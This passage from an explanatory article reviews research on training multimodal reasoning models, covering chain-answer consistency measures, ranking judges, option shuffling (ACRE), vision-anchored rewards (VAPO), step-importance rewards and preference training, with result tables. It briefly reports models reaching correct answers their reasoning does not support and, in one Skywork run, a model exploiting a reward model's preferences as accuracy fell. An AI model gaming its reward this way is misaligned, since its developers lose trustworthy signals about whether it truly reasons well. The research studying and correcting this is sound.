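That was still about the untrained model's level, so answer-only training did no net damage on this measure. But the model lost an early improvement, and the gain in accuracy came entirely from answers that their reasoning chains didn't support. Reliability-conditioned accuracy fell from 52.6% to 48.2% on MMMU but rose from 67.2% to 70.8% on MathVista.

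Jia and colleagues then compared three ways of scoring the chain as well. One used a process reward model, which marks each step as right or wrong. Another had a judge model grade each response separately. In the third, which worked best, the judge ranks all the correct responses to a question at once. If *K* responses are correct, a response that ranks above *b* others and ties with *c* others gets a score of

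$$\tilde s = \frac{b + c/2}{K-1}$$

The method subtracts the average score from each correct response's score and adds the result to the usual reward of 1. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the judge ranks them A first, B and C tied, and D last. Their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the four wrong responses get 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.79 for A, +0.89 for B and C, 0 for D and −0.89 for each wrong response, so it doesn't reinforce D even though D is correct. The ranking also provides a signal when all eight responses are correct, as long as the judge doesn't rate them all equally.

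| Training | Correct | Correct and consistent | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 47.3 | 1.7 |
| Answer reward only | 53.6 | 47.4 | 6.2 |
| With process reward model | 49.1 | 46.8 | 2.3 |
| With separate grades | 53.8 | 52.3 | 1.5 |
| With ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 | 1.2 |

Training with the process reward model kept inconsistency low but gave almost no gain in accuracy. Jia and colleagues suspect that the responses drifted too far from those the reward model was trained to judge. Ranking the responses also gave more stable rewards than grading each one separately. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging four times on the same responses, the variance of the rewards was about 38% lower with ranking.

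None of this shows that the chains describe the image correctly. The ranking judge reads only text, and the measure tests only whether the chain and answer agree. The triangle solution with the invented 70° label would count as correct and consistent.

### Keeping the chain and shuffling the options

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied the same problem in multiple-choice questions about images and videos. For one measure, a judge model decided whether the answer followed from the chain. For the other, the researchers kept the model's chain, shuffled the answer options, asked for a new answer and calculated the percentage of cases in which the answer stayed the same.

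| Training | Chain supports answer, MathVista | Chain supports answer, MMVU | Same answer after shuffling, MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 85.2 | 82.3 | 31.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 81.3 | 79.7 | 49.8 |
| SFT, then ACRE | 87.5 | 82.8 | 74.6 |

MMVU tests expert-level understanding of videos, and ACRE is the researchers' own method. GRPO lowered agreement on the first measure and raised it on the second. Human reviewers also found less agreement after GRPO, but they checked only 50 responses per benchmark. The drop from 88% to 82% on MathVista is therefore a difference of three responses.

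The second measure is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues note that chains often end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C belongs to a different option. A model that repeats C is following its chain literally, yet the measure counts this as inconsistent. The low score after SFT may therefore reflect how chains end more than whether the answers depend on them.

They also found a problem that affects outcome labels too. In one video model trained with GRPO, 18.4% of responses on MMVU had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. An answer-only reward would therefore penalise good chains more often than it rewards bad ones. By contrast, in the self-consistency experiments by Wang, Xu and colleagues, a model that continued from an approved chain nearly always gave the same answer. The models and tasks differed,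 so both results may be right.

ACRE adds a bonus to the GRPO reward that depends on the answers before and after shuffling. If a correct first answer earns 1, the totals are:

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

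If the model's first answer is correct but its answer after the shuffle is wrong, the reward falls by only 0.1. The bonus matters much more for a chain that leads to the correct answer only after the shuffle, which earns 0.9 instead of nothing. ACRE therefore works mostly by giving good chains a second chance. Guesses also benefit, since two independent guesses among four options include the correct one 44% of the time.

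Compared with GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points on two mathematics benchmarks, but training took 24% longer. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. The researchers also compared different bonus settings on MMVU, so that gain is probably somewhat inflated.

### Losing sight of the image

A chain can be consistent with its answer and still become less grounded in the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three multimodal reasoning models at different points in their chains and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose over the early part of the chain, then levelled off or declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that rely heavily on vision, final accuracy was more than two points below its peak.

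Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. Misperceptions of the image made up 55% of the errors and faulty logic 33%. Many of the misperceptions were avoidable, meaning that the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped reasoning earlier. But an error counted as avoidable if stopping at any of several earlier points gave the correct answer, which the researchers acknowledge is a loose standard. On multiple-choice questions, each of these points also gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

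As the chains grew longer, the models also paid less attention to the visual tokens. Attention alone doesn't prove that a model uses an image, so the researchers tried to restore attention by inserting the image again at four points in the chain, or by inserting a reminder such as "I have to look back". Both reduced the late decline, and repeating the image raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. These improvements are better evidence than the drop in attention that the models had been losing information from the image.

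The experiment didn't compare the same models before and after online training, so it doesn't show that the training caused the drift. Favero and colleagues had already found a similar decline in captions. An answer-only reward does little to prevent the drift. In some experiments with black or gray images, online training improved accuracy without any visual information.

Tian and colleagues therefore propose Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), which adds a reward for perception. The method prepares true and false claims about each image, such as "the angle at A is 40°" and "the angle at A is 60°" for the triangle. It interrupts the reasoning chain at several points and asks the model to judge some of the claims. Correct judgements add to the reward for the final answer. The paper reports average gains of 2% to 4% over strong baselines.

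This reward can detect a model that has lost access to the image's details halfway through a chain. But it tests the model on the prepared claims, not on the statements in its chain, so a model could judge correctly that the angle at A is 40° and still invent a label at B.

### Rewarding the decisive steps

Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, add rewards for individual steps. Their method has an offline stage, but this stage selects important steps from worked solutions and doesn't involve preference pairs. The model reads the question and the opening steps of a solution, then completes it 16 times. It repeats this with one more step included. If the share of completions that reach the correct answer changes from *q* to *p*, the importance of the added step is

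$$K = p\,\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A step that raises the share from 20% to 80% scores 0.83, while one that raises it from 80% to 90% scores only 0.04. But a misleading step that lowers the share from 80% to 20% also scores 0.83, because the formula doesn't depend on whether a step helps.

The method keeps about the top third of the steps. In the online stage, GRPO trains the model to continue from just before one of these steps, rewarding both the step and the answer. The offline stage then repeats with the updated model, because steps that were difficult may now be easy. Deng and colleagues also turn multiple-choice questions into open ones, which reduces lucky guesses.

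The step reward raised MathVista accuracy from 67.5% to 69.8% and the average over five benchmarks by 1.1 points. Ten reviewers checked 500 sampled cases from each of four benchmarks for correct answers with clearly flawed reasoning. The trained model produced fewer such answers than Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, by an average of 2.5% to 4.7% depending on the benchmark.

A human check like this is better evidence about soundness than another accuracy score. But other groups trained the two comparison models with different data, so the difference may not come from the step reward. That reward also depends on matching each step to keywords from a reference solution. If the keyword for a step in the triangle problem were "70°", the invented label would match it too.

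### Preference training as a preparation

Developers who use both preference training and online reinforcement learning usually do the preference training first, as in InternVL3.5 and Skywork R1V2. The Qwen3-VL recipe has no preference stage, and AndesVL uses MPO for some models and online training for others.

The Skywork developers raise two objections to earlier preference training for multimodal reasoning. One is that a choice between two responses can't represent a problem with several valid solutions whose intermediate steps differ. The other is that most reward models score only the text, not how the reasoning relates to the image. Skywork's own reward model takes the image into account, which addresses the second objection, but the first remains because MPO still trains on pairs.

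They compared SFT, MPO, and MPO followed by GRPO. OlympiadBench contains science and mathematics problems from international competitions.

| Training | Hallucination rate | MMMU | MathVista | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.1 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 54.6 |
| MPO | 8.7 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.6 |
| MPO, then GRPO | 9.1 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 62.6 |

GRPO added 2.0 points on OlympiadBench but at most 0.5 on the other two benchmarks, and hallucination rose slightly. The developers say that zero advantages limited GRPO, particularly after MPO. This seems at odds with the InternVL3.5 results, where MPO made the later online stage more productive. A stronger starting model writes better responses, but it also answers more questions correctly on every attempt, and those questions then provide no training signal. The outcome may depend on whether the training set contains enough hard questions.

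Too much preference training can also reduce accuracy. In one Skywork run with MPO, MMMU accuracy peaked at 73.6% after 750 iterations and fell to 68.9% by iteration 2,420. The developers link the drop to the model exploiting the reward model's preferences.

In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) use preference training only to teach a model how to format its response, and leave correctness to the online stage. Both responses in each pair have the correct answer, but only the chosen one places its reasoning and answer between the required markers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,000 such pairs, using DPO with an SFT loss, and then applied GRPO.

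To test this separation, they also made mixed pairs that differed in both correctness and format. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks. The last two rows show results for pairs made with larger models from the same family.

| Pairs | After preference training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| Format and correctness | 47.7 | 48.7 |
| Made with a 72B model | 44.9 | 49.0 |
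| Made with a 32B model | 42.9 | 46.4 |

The mixed pairs gave a slightly better model at first, but the format-only pairs led to a better one after GRPO. Chen and colleagues argue that a model explores less during online training if it has learned one particular way to solve the problems. The 1.3-point difference is small and comes from one comparison.

Format can't fully explain the first-stage gain, either. Training on the format-only pairs raised the original model's average of 43.3 by 4.0 points, although every response in them had the correct answer. The chosen responses came from a copy of the model that had already been trained briefly with GRPO and averaged 47.9 on the same benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had removed responses whose reasoning didn't match the answer. The preference stage may therefore have taught the model much of what the copy had learned through online reinforcement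 learning, along with the format.
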